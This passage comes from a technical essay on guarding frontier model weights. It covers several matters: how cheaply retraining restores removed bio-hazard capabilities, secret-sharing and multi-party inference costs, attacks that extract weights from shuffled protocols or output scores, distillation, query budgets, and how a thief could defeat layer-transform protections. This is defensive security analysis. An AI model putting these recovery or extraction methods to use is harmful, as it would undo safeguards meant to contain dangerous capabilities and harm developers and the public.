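| REX (Jin and colleagues) | 35 billion | 250 million tokens of general instructions | From 32.4 to 63.0 per cent on WMDP-Bio |

The REX result is the most worrying, because the retraining data contained no life sciences. Jin and colleagues emphasise a better figure, 42.8 per cent, which they got by reattaching the hazardous experts, training the whole model and removing them again. That method is useful to a developer preparing a model for release, but a custodian who holds only the base can't use it. When the base was trained alone, it returned almost exactly to its score before the cleanup. The same happened in a second model, which scored 64.3 per cent before the cleanup and 64.6 after retraining. A third recovered less. Training on unrelated text therefore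 seems to have undone the whole cleanup in at least two of the three models, and training on virology papers would presumably raise the scores further. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on unrelated text, the score on biological threats didn't rise at all.

Selective gradient masking resisted retraining as well as filtering did in the same test. Shilov and colleagues needed 92 million tokens of biology text to bring either their model or a strictly filtered one up to the level of an ordinary model, 85 million for a mildly filtered one, and only 13 million for one treated with RMU. They mixed the biology with an equal amount of other text, so full recovery took about 184 million tokens, or 5 per cent of the 3.7 billion used in the original training. Even when a model was trained without the material, recovery therefore takes far less than the 100 per cent of the original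 training required under secret sharing, because the model already has everything else that a language model needs.

The GRAM test was much milder. Roland and colleagues say it models a limited adversary, and they expect that more data or computing power would partly restore the capability even in filtered models.

O'Brien and colleagues' run of 10,000 steps was longer than any they found in comparable work, yet took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. They acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, but argue that good training text would be the bottleneck. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

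### What an outsider could rebuild

That reply depends on where the training text comes from. Roland and colleagues trained their virology adapter on papers from Europe PMC, a repository of biomedical literature. On the settings they report, this took roughly 80 million tokens (half of them ordinary text), which is 0.5 per cent of what the base needed. At the same proportion, an outsider with the base of a model that cost $78 million to train could make a similar adapter for about $390,000. Guarding the developer's adapter therefore does little to stop someone who can download the same papers. But if the adapter was trained on unpublished laboratory results, the outsider can't recreate it without getting those results.

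Larger modules would cost more to recreate. Roland and colleagues note that their tests favoured adapters because they used little special data and trained on it only once. They add that adapters may lack the capacity to absorb a capability that takes very long training. A developer who needed a larger module for such a capability would also have a secret that was harder to copy.

The base may supply much of the capability. In a 200-million-parameter version of GRAM, the base without the relevant modules predicted text from the removed domains as well as an ordinary model that had completed 69 per cent of its training. Roland and colleagues reply that a small model's progress in any domain is mostly general progress in language, which ordinary text teaches just as well. In their tests the percentage fell as models grew, plausibly because more of what a large model learns from virology papers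 is specific to virology. But how well a model predicts a paper's text is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. A frontier base with strong general reasoning might work out some of what the papers would have taught it.

When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a relevant passage, the models still answered questions about it well. The researchers point out that a person with the same search tool as the model could also find the passage, so the model may add little. They also combined filtering with a later treatment that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text. This prevented the models from using such passages, but no defence they tried withstood the combination of retraining and supplied passages.

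Some capabilities may not separate cleanly. Cloud and colleagues observe that general biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon, and Roland and colleagues concede that every method may fail where harmful and useful abilities overlap heavily. I expect this overlap to be a bigger problem for cyberattacks than for virology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the training data, but finding a hole in a program draws on the same skill as fixing one. The tests described here measure how well a model answers questions about security or predicts the text of security papers, not how well it can break into a server.

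### Text that nobody labelled

All these methods need someone to label which training text is sensitive, and no one can label trillions of tokens perfectly. If a filter misses a virology paper, the base model learns from it in full. An adapter has the same weakness because it is added to a filtered base model.

Gradient masking can do better because the reserved weights, once trained on labelled virology text, also respond to unlabelled virology text. They reduce the model's error on it, which leaves less for the other weights to learn. Researchers call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it in a model of 64 million parameters trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the capability to be removed. They left 20 per cent of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained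 on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leak was equivalent to less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish. In their tests, leakage fell as model size increased up to 64 million parameters.

Roland and colleagues hid half the labels in a 400-million-parameter version of their experiment. The GRAM base then predicted text from the removed domains as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60 per cent of its training, compared with 85 per cent for filtering and adapters. They say they have not yet confirmed that absorption is the reason for the difference.

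Spanish is much easier to tell from English than dangerous virology is from ordinary medicine, so the leak of under 1 per cent is probably optimistic. Absorption also needs some correct labels to start from. If a capability emerges from text that nobody thought dangerous, the developer has no examples to train the module on.

### Storing the module

The module is an ordinary, fairly small file. Each module or adapter in the 800-million-parameter model has 49 million weights, or 98 megabytes at 2 bytes per weight. In the 5-billion-parameter model, a module is about 7 per cent the size of the base. At that proportion, a module for our 2-terabyte model would be 140 gigabytes.

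The developer could encrypt the module and split its key among five custodians with Shamir's scheme, so that any three together could decrypt the module. This would be safer than giving the unencrypted module to one custodian and the base to another, as in the two-server database, because those two could combine the parts whenever they liked. With a separate key for each module, the developer could require four custodians for virology and two for private code.

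The owner must encrypt the module once many people have the base. An association constraint protects a pair only while some holders lack each half. If the base runs on thousands of machines, or the developer publishes it, every likely attacker already has the base and needs only the module. The constraint on the pair then becomes a singleton constraint on the module, which the owner meets by encrypting it. A module that is dangerous alone, for instance because it has memorised passages from secret laboratory notes, needs encryption from the start.

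If the dangerous capability sits in a separate module, secret sharing only has to protect that module. This improves on splitting the whole model because the base can stay online while the module stays locked up. But an attacker could get the capability either by collecting enough shares to reconstruct the key or by retraining the base, and secret sharing does not make retraining more expensive.

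O'Brien and colleagues suggest an even simpler module for models that stay on the developer's servers. The developer could keep the dangerous knowledge in a database of documents and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users. Custodians could encrypt those documents like any others, and the developer could update the base model without making a new module.

Weights are less convenient in this respect because a module works with the internal numbers of one particular base. A developer who changes the base may have to retrain the module as well. The better REX result depended on having the hazardous experts attached while the base was trained further. Custodians holding such a module would have to release it to the developer for each such update and trust the developer not to keep a copy.

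## Can custodians run a model from its shares without reconstructing it?

Anyone who reassembles a model in order to run it can also copy it. Custodians could avoid this by computing directly on the shares. Cryptographers have worked on this since the 1980s as multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result from inputs split into shares without any of them seeing those inputs. In principle it works for any program, including a frontier model, but it is extremely slow in practice.

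### Multiplying by public numbers

Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying weights by inputs and adding the results. If the inputs are public, the custodians can do this on Shamir shares without exchanging messages.

A tiny layer with weights 3 and 5 and the public input (2, 1) has a true output of 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11. As in the earlier examples, the arithmetic is modulo 17 and any two of three custodians can recover a secret. The dealer hides the first weight in the line 3 + 4z and the second in 5 + 6z, and each custodian applies the public input to its own shares.

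| Custodian | Share of the weight 3 | Share of the weight 5 | 2 × first share + 1 × second share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 11 | 25 = 8 |
| 2 | 11 | 0 | 22 = 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 6 | 36 = 2 |

The results 8, 5 and 2 lie on the line 11 + 14z, so interpolating any two of them gives 11 without anyone having to reconstruct either weight.

A language model has dozens of layers, however, and the custodians can't publish the first layer's output to use as a public input to the second. Each output gives an equation in the secret weights, and with enough equations anyone could solve for them. The custodians therefore have to keep the intermediate results in shares. Making the user's prompt public saves them very little work, because from the second layer on they have to multiply shared weights by shared inputs.

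### Multiplying two shared numbers

Suppose the custodians need to multiply the weight 3, which they hold as 7, 11 and 15, by a hidden value of 2, which they hold as 3, 4 and 5, points on the line 2 + z. If each custodian multiplies its own two shares, they get 4, 10 and 7 modulo 17. These products lie on a parabola, 6 + 11z + 4z², so two custodians can no longer recover the answer, 6. All three still can, but multiplying by another shared number would produce a cubic, which three points don't determine.

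The usual remedy, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, hides both numbers behind random masks. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PermLLM*, describe it for two parties. With three custodians and Shamir shares, multiplying x by y works like this:

1. In advance, a dealer draws two random masks, u and v, computes w = uv, and gives the custodians shares of all three. Suppose u = 9, v = 4 and w = 36 = 2, and the dealer uses the lines 9 + 2z, 4 + 5z and 2 + 3z.
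2. Each custodian subtracts its share of u from its share of x, and its share of v from its share of y, and sends the results to the others. Together they reconstruct d = x − u = 3 − 9 = 11 and e = y − v = 2 − 4 = 15.
3. Custodian number i computes de + dvᵢ + euᵢ + wᵢ, where uᵢ, vᵢ and wᵢ are its shares of the masks and their product.

The custodians end up with 9, 12 and 15. These lie on 6 + 3z, a straight line that again needs only two custodians, and the secret is 6, as it should be. The method works because

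xy = (d + u)(e + v) = de + dv + eu + uv.

Since d and e are public, the custodians only have to add shared numbers and multiply them by public ones. Publishing 11 and 15 reveals nothing about 3 and 2, because each mask was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16.

In step 2 the custodians have to exchange messages and wait for one another, which cryptographers call a round. All the multiplications within one layer can be done in the same round, but the next layer can't begin until that round ends.

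Like the random numbers in Shamir's scheme, the masks must be fresh, as Ma, Li and Schmid point out in *FuseFSS* (2026). Weights are an exception because they stay the same from one query to the next. Zheng and colleagues mask each weight and publish the result only once, and after that they need fresh masks only for the inputs. Otherwise, custodians of a trillion-parameter model would have to publish a trillion masked weights for every token.

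The dealer is a weak point. A dealer who remembers that u was 9 and learns the published 11 can add them to get 20 = 3, the secret weight. The dealer and any one custodian could recover the whole model this way, even under a 3-of-5 rule. The custodians can generate the masks jointly instead, but that takes more computing and network traffic, which the fastest published results often leave out.

### Rounding, softmax and activation functions

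Shares have to be whole numbers, while weights are fractions. *TruncFormer* (Yubeaton, Mo and colleagues, 2024) converts them by multiplying each fraction by a large constant and rounding. With a constant of 100, for example, 0.37 becomes 37 and 1.25 becomes 125. Multiplying these gives 4,625, which is 10,000 times the true product instead of 100 times, so the custodians have to drop the last two digits. Otherwise, the numbers would grow with every multiplication until they no longer fitted in the field.

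The custodians can't round a shared number by each dropping digits from their own share. Suppose two custodians hold 7,000 and 7,625, which add up to 4,625 modulo 10,000. If each drops the last two digits, they have 70 and 76, which add up to 146 instead of 46. This happens because the sum of the original shares wrapped around at 10,000 and the sum of the shortened shares doesn't. To round exactly, the custodians have to work out whether the original sum wrapped without showing each other their shares, and that takes another exchange of messages.

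Yubeaton and colleagues estimated that this kind of rounding takes 91 to over 99 per cent of the time in multi-party inference with Llama-7B, depending on the task. They based the estimate on timings of single operations because running the whole model would have taken too much computation. They suggest rounding only where a number could otherwise become too large for the field, instead of after every multiplication. Other protocols have different bottlenecks.

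Activation functions, the nonlinear functions a network applies to each neuron's output, cause a different difficulty. A common one, GELU, is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. Protocols usually approximate it with a different simple formula on each interval of inputs. The custodians must then apply the right formula without learning which one it is, but a custodian can't tell from its share whether the input is even positive.

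Softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1, requires exponentials and a division. A field offers only addition and multiplication, so Yubeaton and colleagues approximate the exponential as

eˣ ≈ (1 + x/256)²⁵⁶.

The custodians can approximate e^x as (1 + x/256)^256, which they compute by squaring eight times. For x = 1 this gives 2.713, while the true value is 2.718. Each squaring is a masked multiplication of the kind described above, and many also need rounding. *Accelerating Private Large Transformers Inference through Fine-grained Collaborative Computation* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that softmax alone takes 300 rounds and 1.4 gigabytes of traffic in BERT-base, a small language model from 2018. If the custodians are in different cities and a round takes 20 milliseconds, they spend six seconds waiting for messages, however fast their computers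 are.

Newer protocols reduce the number of rounds with a technique called function secret sharing. The dealer draws a random mask r and splits the function, adjusted for r, into two keys. The custodians publish the masked number x + r, and each applies its own key to it. This gives them shares of the function's value at x without exchanging further messages. But each key works only once, so the custodians need new keys for every number that passes through an activation function.

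FuseFSS, by Ma and colleagues, uses such keys on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. It processed 128 tokens with GPT-Neo, an older open model, in 5.1 seconds, using 3.9 gigabytes of traffic and 65.7 gigabytes of keys. SIGMA, the earlier GPU system they compared it with, took 6.3 seconds and used 4.3 gigabytes of traffic and 81.8 gigabytes of keys.

GPUs are not well suited to this work. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) explains that GPUs have no fast way to multiply matrices of 64-bit whole numbers. They are built for approximate arithmetic. Rounding errors do little harm in an ordinary network, but a single rounding error in a share changes the secret.

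### Seconds and gigabytes per token

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), the broadest survey of costs, audited 62 systems published between 2022 and July 2026. The largest model run under a conventional protocol had 0.34 billion parameters in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, and no one has exceeded that since. Two later systems handled larger models under weaker conditions. One encrypted only part of a 70-billion-parameter model, and the other ran a 16.4-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that uses about 2.8 billion parameters per token.

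Das and colleagues also projected what four leading systems would need to run larger models. The table gives the time and, where reported, the traffic for one token.

| System | Who computes | Measured, 7–13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties who must not collude, and a trusted dealer | 23–38 s, 12–19 GB | 115 s, 58 GB | 384 s, 188 GB |
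| PUMA | Three parties, no two of whom may collude | 164 s, 2.1 GB | 27 min, 21 GB | 2.6 h, 119 GB |
| BumbleBee | The user and the model's owner | 832 s, 5.6 GB | 2.3 h, 18 GB | 13 h, 43 GB |
| NEXUS, 32 queries at a time | The model's owner, on encrypted input | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |

Ordinary inference with a 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds per token, so these systems are between a thousand and a hundred thousand times slower. The table is not a ranking, because Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems could be compared directly. The systems in every other pair differed in security assumptions, hardware or what they counted as overhead.

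SIGMA looks fastest partly because its times exclude key preparation. The keys came to 255–419 gigabytes per run for the measured models, and would reach 1.4 terabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters and 4.9 terabytes for one with 405 billion. Delivering 1.4 terabytes of keys over a 9.4-gigabit-per-second network takes about 20 minutes, ten times as long as the computation that uses them.

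Speed also depends on the network between the custodians. PUMA's figures come from a 20-gigabit local network. On a 100-megabit connection, the traffic for one token of a 70-billion-parameter model would take between 24 and 77 minutes to send, depending on the system. Even a good connection adds a lot of time. For BERT-large, Ma and colleagues measured 3.0 seconds of computation and projected 23.4 seconds over a network carrying 400 megabytes a second with a delay of 4 milliseconds. Custodians on different continents would have much longer delays.

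FuseFSS is 19 to 33 per cent faster than SIGMA on the models Ma and colleagues tested, which barely narrows a gap of a thousand times or more. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) report in *Confidential LLM Inference* that GPU enclaves, which protect weights with hardware instead of shares, slow a model down by only 4 to 8 per cent.

If SIGMA's projected time and key size per token kept growing at the same rate, a frontier model with a trillion parameters would need about 12 minutes and 9 terabytes of keys for each token. A 500-token answer, less than a page and a half of text, would take about four days and more than 4 petabytes of keys. This is a long extrapolation. Das and colleagues' method predicted SIGMA's time on a 13-billion-parameter model to within 8 per cent from its results on smaller ones, but a trillion-parameter model is 77 times the size of the largest one they had measurements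 for.

A mixture-of-experts model such as Mistral's Large 4 should need less computation, because it uses only 52 billion parameters for each token. If the custodians could skip the unused experts, the same answer might take closer to the 16 hours or so projected for a 70-billion-parameter model. The simplest way would be to let everyone see which experts the router picks. That would reveal something about the prompt, which may not matter if the prompt is public, but it would also reveal something about the router's weights.

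Running a frontier model on shares might therefore be tolerable for an occasional yes-or-no question, but it is not feasible for tasks like writing software for hours. Such long tasks account for much of frontier models' value.

### Protocols that don't split the weights

Many of these protocols wouldn't help custodians at any speed, because they leave the complete weights in one place. Das and colleagues count 49 of 62 systems as protecting both the user's input and the model, but in a typical two-party design, protecting the model means hiding the weights from the customer. The company still keeps a complete copy, which a thief who broke in could steal. PermLLM and the system built by Chen and colleagues both work this way.

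Other protocols treat the weights as public and hide only the user's input. FuseFSS does so by default, although Ma and colleagues say that it can be combined with layers whose weights are secret-shared. The largest models have also been run in work on open models. *Maverick* (2026) lets a laptop use the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 at 7 to 15 tokens per second by handing most of the work to a server, but at that size it only checks the server's results and doesn't hide the input. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) lets a user run Llama 2-70B with 179 megabytes of local storage instead of 140 gigabytes. Both systems assume that the server may see the weights, which custodians want to prevent.

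PUMA is much closer to what custodians need. Its three servers hold shares of both the weights and the input, and any two could restore the secret, so it amounts to a 2-of-3 split. Like 55 of the 62 systems, it assumes that every party follows the protocol, even if some study what they see. That is a strong assumption for custodians, because one of them may be working for an attacker. A custodian who sends a false value during a masked multiplication can change the answer, and may learn something from how it changes. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-party protocol that stays secure against a party who cheats. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) reports tests with larger groups of 11 to 63 parties, using polynomials that each carry several secrets.

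Custodians might also share only the detachable module that holds a dangerous capability. In *SPRINT* (2026), the model's owner secret-shares an adapter fine-tuned on private data. Even if the base model is public, sharing only the adapter saves less work than the adapter's small size suggests. Once a layer has used the adapter, its output depends on secret weights and has to stay in shares through all the remaining layers. Custodians can multiply those shares by the base model's public weights without exchanging messages, but they still have to exchange messages to compute each softmax and activation function.

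### A shortcut that leaked the weights

In 2024, PermLLM seemed to have closed most of the gap. It ran ChatGLM-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, at about 3 seconds per token over a 1-gigabit connection with a 10-millisecond delay, and used only about 20 megabits of traffic per token. It did this by having the user compute activation functions and softmax on the actual intermediate numbers rather than on shares. The protocol gives the user these numbers in shuffled order. The user applies the function to them and returns the results as shares, and the protocol undoes the shuffle.

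They acknowledged that shuffling does not give perfect secrecy but argued that it is safe in practice. A list of 4,096 numbers has more than 2⁴³²⁵⁰ possible orders, too many for anyone to guess the right one.

Attackers don't need to guess the order, though. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) take lists that a protocol has shuffled differently, align them to a common order, and use the aligned numbers to extract the weights. In tests on two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, the aligned lists had mean squared errors between a billionth and a millionth. Once the lists are aligned, an attacker who sees a linear layer's inputs and outputs can set up equations for its weights, as in the two-weight example.

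Users' prompts were exposed too. Ritual's *Cascade* recovered them from shuffled intermediate numbers and broke three protocols, including PermLLM. The number of possible orders, however large, is evidently a poor measure of security, so custodians should probably judge speed by the protocols that reveal no intermediate results, such as PUMA and SIGMA.

### What the answers give away

Multi-party computation guarantees that a coalition below the threshold learns only what it can infer from its own inputs and the output. What it infers from the output is unavoidable, because the purpose of running the model is to get that output.

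In the two-weight example, a user who submitted (2, 1) received 11. If the same user submits (1, 0), the answer is 1 × 3 + 0 × 5 = 3, which is the first weight. The second weight is 11 − 2 × 3 = 5. The user has extracted the entire model with two permitted queries, even though the custodians' shares remain secret.

A language model's weights are not this easy to recover, because there are so many of them and softmax and activation functions come between the layers. But the last step is linear. The model multiplies a list of a few thousand internal numbers by a large table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues noted that a user who collects many complete sets of scores gains information about this table. The scores for 130,000 tokens all come from those few thousand numbers, so they follow a pattern that depends on the table.

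Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that this works on commercial services. For under $20 in queries, they extracted the final table of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, up to a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the scores. This also revealed the length of the models' internal lists, which is 1,024 numbers for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They estimated that extracting GPT-3.5 Turbo's table would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then restricted what their interfaces return.

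In a model like ChatGLM-6B, with a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens and internal lists of 4,096 numbers, this table has about 530 million weights, nearly 9 per cent of the total. The fraction would be much smaller in a trillion-parameter model. Custodians can block the attack by choosing the next token while the scores are still in shares and revealing only that token. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, PUMA took about six seconds and 2,500 rounds to find the highest of 100,000 scores. This adds little to the time and communication that running a large model on shares already requires.

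The custodians do have to reveal the tokens themselves. One token from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, and a 2-terabyte weight file contains 16 trillion bits. If the weights couldn't be compressed, copying them exactly from the model's text would take at least 940 billion tokens.

But a competitor can make an approximate copy by distillation, without obtaining the exact weights. In the warning described earlier, the American agencies cited billions of tokens taken this way. The copy may be worse than the original, but that is little protection if it retains a dangerous capability the custodians want to contain.

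### How many answers are too many?

Research on a proposed model format called OML has put this limit in general terms. The letters stand for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Users would run an OML model on their own computers, but it would work properly only with the owner's permission for each input. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming "Open AI"*, define resistance to copying through a test:

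1. The attacker receives the protected model and may obtain permission for N inputs of its choice.
2. The attacker then builds a model of its own that needs no permissions.
3. The attacker wins if, on a new input, its model's answer is very likely to be close to the original's.

A format resists extraction if no attacker with a given amount of computing time and N permitted queries has more than a small chance of winning. The definition does not cover attackers who make more than N queries.

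Cheng (2025) argues in *OML* that perfect protection is impossible because an attacker with unlimited permitted queries can reconstruct the function from the answers alone. In the extreme case, the attacker asks every possible question and records the answers. This also works against a model that custodians run on shares, since the attacker needs only the answers, regardless of how the custodians computed them.

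Nobody will ever copy a model by submitting every possible prompt, because a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹¹ different prompts of 100 tokens. The practical danger is that another model can learn from a tiny sample of the answers and fill in the rest. Cheng uses learning theory, the mathematics of how many examples a learner needs, to calculate a cap on the number of answers from a model's complexity and the required accuracy. He concludes that owners must enforce query budgets.

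Custodians are well placed to enforce a limit on how much the model is used. In an ordinary hosted service, one company sets the limit and can also lift it. If three of five custodians must take part in every computation, each can keep its own count and stop when the limit is reached, so nobody can exceed it without three custodians willing to continue.

Choosing the size of the query budget is harder, because a small budget is enough to copy a narrow capability. The virology adapter described earlier was trained on about 40 million tokens of research papers. If a similar amount of a model's answers would do, a user limited to 100,000 tokens a day could collect them in 400 days, and someone with 400 accounts could collect them in one. The custodians would need to know who is behind each account, or else limit the total across all users. But a total of 40 million tokens would give each user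 of a service with a million users only 40 tokens. Query budgets therefore look workable for a restricted model with a few dozen known users, but nearly useless for a public one.

Computing on shares is currently so slow that it limits how much text the model can produce. At the projected 115 seconds per token for a 70-billion-parameter model, one installation would need more than 3,600 years to produce a billion tokens. A deliberate token budget would become necessary if the protocols got thousands of times faster, or if the custodians reassembled the model to run it at normal speed.

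Custodians can also screen what users ask. If they only want to protect the weights, they can leave prompts readable, since hiding them doesn't make the weights any safer. They can then refuse dangerous requests, along with series of questions that seem meant to collect training data for another model. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three custodians can block a request by refusing it, because the other two can't compute the answer alone. Ma and colleagues warn that abuse is harder to detect when private inference hides prompts from the provider. For such services, they suggest checking users' identities, limiting how often each user may ask, and auditing the final answers.

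## What do layer sharding and sealed hardware protect at lower cost?

Computing on shares is slow because the custodians hide every intermediate number from one another. A divided model runs faster if each custodian can see and run its own part of the weights, or if a sealed machine assembles the whole model after enough custodians agree.

### Passing the calculation from one custodian to the next

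A language model applies its layers in a fixed order, so each custodian can hold a block of consecutive layers in readable form. The first custodian turns the prompt into lists of numbers, one for each token, runs its layers and sends the resulting lists to the second. The last custodian picks the next token and sends it back to the first. Engineers call this pipeline parallelism and use it for models that don't fit on one machine.

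Each custodian sends only 16 kilobytes per token, as a list of 8,192 numbers at 2 bytes each. By comparison, the projected traffic for running a 70-billion-parameter model on shares with SIGMA was 58 gigabytes per token.

In return, each custodian sees more. It knows its own weights and every list that enters or leaves its block. The first custodian also sees the prompt, and the last sees the answer. The custodians on either side of a block together know what went into it and what came out. They could save these pairs, one for every token, and use them to train a substitute for the missing layers. The experiments that retrained pruned models used ordinary text without such pairs, so their results probably overstate how much training custodians who have been running a pipeline would need to recover the model.

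*Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim, 2024) is an early proposal of this kind. The model's owner runs a client machine that holds the first and last layers and the table that turns tokens into numbers. Outside servers hold the layers in between. These servers don't communicate directly with each other, and the client doesn't disclose which layers they have. Three servers run copies of each block of layers, and the client accepts a result if most of them agree. Honest servers can differ slightly in rounding, so the client compares fingerprints of the results, which stay similar when the results are similar.

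In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, the client kept 1.5 billion of the 8 billion parameters, and outside servers held the rest in two blocks of 3.3 billion each. Generating 150 tokens took 212 seconds, compared with 5 seconds on a single machine. Most of the delay came from the network, partly because the system resent each server its stored results from earlier tokens at every step. A better implementation could avoid much of that.

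Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim argue that the servers can't reconstruct the model as long as one server is honest. The servers can't make an exact copy, but they might be able to replace a missing block by retraining. As in PermLLM, the owner also keeps the complete model.

### Pieces that stop fitting together

Readable layers stay usable after they are copied, so a thief who copies one block in March and another in June can join them. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues at Pluralis Research, 2025) describes a way to make blocks from different times incompatible. The method is intended for volunteers who would train and run a model together over the internet and share the income. An attacker could repeatedly join such a group under new names until they had held every block.

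Their protocol inserts a random matrix T and its inverse between neighbouring blocks. The two cancel, so the model gives the same answers. The first custodian multiplies its last table of weights, V, by T, and the second multiplies its first table, U, by the inverse:

x V U = x (VT) (T⁻¹U).

Both then delete T.

For example, let V have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), let U be a single column with the entries 3 and 1, and let the input be (1, 2). The first custodian computes 1 × (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 1) = (7, 4) and sends it to the second, which computes 7 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 25.

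Let T have rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Half a minute later, the custodians apply another random matrix, S, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2).

| | First custodian's table | List sent on | Second custodian's table | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | (1, 2), (3, 1) | (7, 4) | 3, 1 | 25 |
| After T | (4, 3), (7, 4) | (18, 11) | 2, −1 | 25 |
| After S | (7, 10), (11, 15) | (29, 40) | 5, −3 | 25 |

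A thief who took the first table after T and the second after S would get 18 × 5 − 11 × 3 = 57. To make the tables compatible, the thief needs S, which turns (18, 11) into (29, 40). If more transforms were applied between the two thefts, the thief needs the product of all of them, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix.

Here the second custodian briefly had S, because the first custodian sent it. Anyone who controlled the second custodian then could use S to go back one step. The protocol therefore makes newcomers wait two steps before they receive a block, so that at least one transform they never saw lies in between. The protection also depends on the custodians deleting old transforms. If one of them secretly keeps a log of these, a thief who finds it can join blocks from any of the dates it covers.

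Some layers in real networks have no table that can absorb a transform, so the protocol adds a matrix to do it. Most of the tests use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, because rounding errors grow much faster with other kinds. Even with orthogonal matrices, rounding errors build up in 16-bit weights until the model becomes useless, so each participant applies the transforms to a high-precision copy on disk and loads a rounded version into the GPU.

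### What the transforms cost

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 transforms to Qwen 2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2-1B, enough for about three and a half days of use at one transform every 30 seconds. At 32-bit precision, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. For Llama, a transform every 30 seconds added about 3 per cent to latency, 0.1 per cent to network traffic and 10 per cent to GPU memory.

The pipeline causes more delay than the transforms but is still far faster than multi-party computation. Long and colleagues cite a speed of 6 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model on Petals, a system in which volunteers each run some of the layers. SIGMA's projected time for a model of that size was 115 seconds per token, nearly 700 times as long.

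The protocol also works during training, where it added 1.6 per cent to the training time. This is its most interesting advantage over secret sharing, which needs a dealer who has the complete file. If the custodians train the model in separate blocks from the start, nobody ever has the complete file. The training tests used three sizes of GPT-2, all very small by current standards. Long and colleagues cite a public run that trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model over the internet in a pipeline, but training a frontier model this way would mean working at a much larger scale.

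### How much it costs to repair mismatched blocks

To measure the protection, Long and colleagues define an excludability ratio:

excludability ratio = computing needed to obtain an equivalent model ÷ computing used to train the original.

An equivalent model performs within a chosen tolerance of the original. The ratio is the same as the recovery cost, except that the numerator includes the computing an attacker uses to take part in the protocol as well as any later training.

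They tested it by stitching together a Llama 3.2-1B model whose layers all came from different time steps. Its perplexity was over 60,000, about as bad as that of random weights. Training it to a perplexity of 20, close to the original's 19 or so, took at least 60 per cent of the computing needed to train a model from scratch to the same level. Reaching a stricter target of 17 took about 80 per cent.

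For a model that cost $78 million to train, a ratio of 0.6 would mean $47 million. Long and colleagues consider even a ratio of 0.1 very likely to be out of reach for individual attackers and small coalitions. But for this model that would be $7.8 million, which a government or a rival company could easily pay.

The 60 per cent figure is probably too high for a small group of custodians. The experiment had a mismatch at every boundary between layers, but five custodians with one block each have only four boundaries. It also trained the stolen weights, even though they were correct apart from the bridge matrices. A thief could instead train only the four missing bridge matrices. In this model, each has 2,048 × 2,048 entries, or 4.2 million, so the four contain 17 million numbers, less than 2 per cent of the model.

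If the same text passes through the model at both times, a thief can use the lists at the boundary to solve for the bridge matrix without training anything. In the small example, (18, 11) and (29, 40) give two equations for the four entries of S, and a second pair of lists would usually supply the other two. For Llama 3.2-1B, the thief would need at least 2,048 pairs. Each token gives one pair, so a text of about 1,500 words would provide that many.

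Long and colleagues acknowledge that this attack would bring the ratio close to zero, but consider it impractical because the protocol sends each input to one of many pipelines at random, so an attacker is very unlikely to process the same text twice. A participant could instead inject artificial numbers to force a match, but the others could detect this by checking whether its output looks normal. These defences suit a crowd of volunteers better than five custodians with a single pipeline. A thief with access to one custodian's machine in March and its neighbour's in June could submit the same 1,500 words both times through an ordinary user account, without producing any abnormal numbers.

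The protocol also needs most participants to be honest, and it becomes much less secure as an attacker's share of the computers grows. Suppose a model has ten blocks with ten copies of each, and the protocol randomly assigns computers to them at every step for a million steps, or nearly a year. By Long and colleagues' formula, an attacker with 0.1 per cent of the computers has about one chance in two billion of ever holding blocks that fit together. With 1 per cent, the chance is 76 per cent. The protocol would reduce this risk by keeping computers in the same block instead of reassigning them at every step.

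A coalition that holds every block at the same time has the complete model, regardless of the transforms. So does a thief who breaks into all the custodians' systems and keeps access, because the thief receives each new transform when the custodians do.

### Why refreshed shares have a proof

These transforms resemble the proactive refresh of secret shares, which also prevents pieces from different periods from being usefully combined. With refreshed shares, however, a thief who stays below the threshold in every period provably cannot recognise the right secret.

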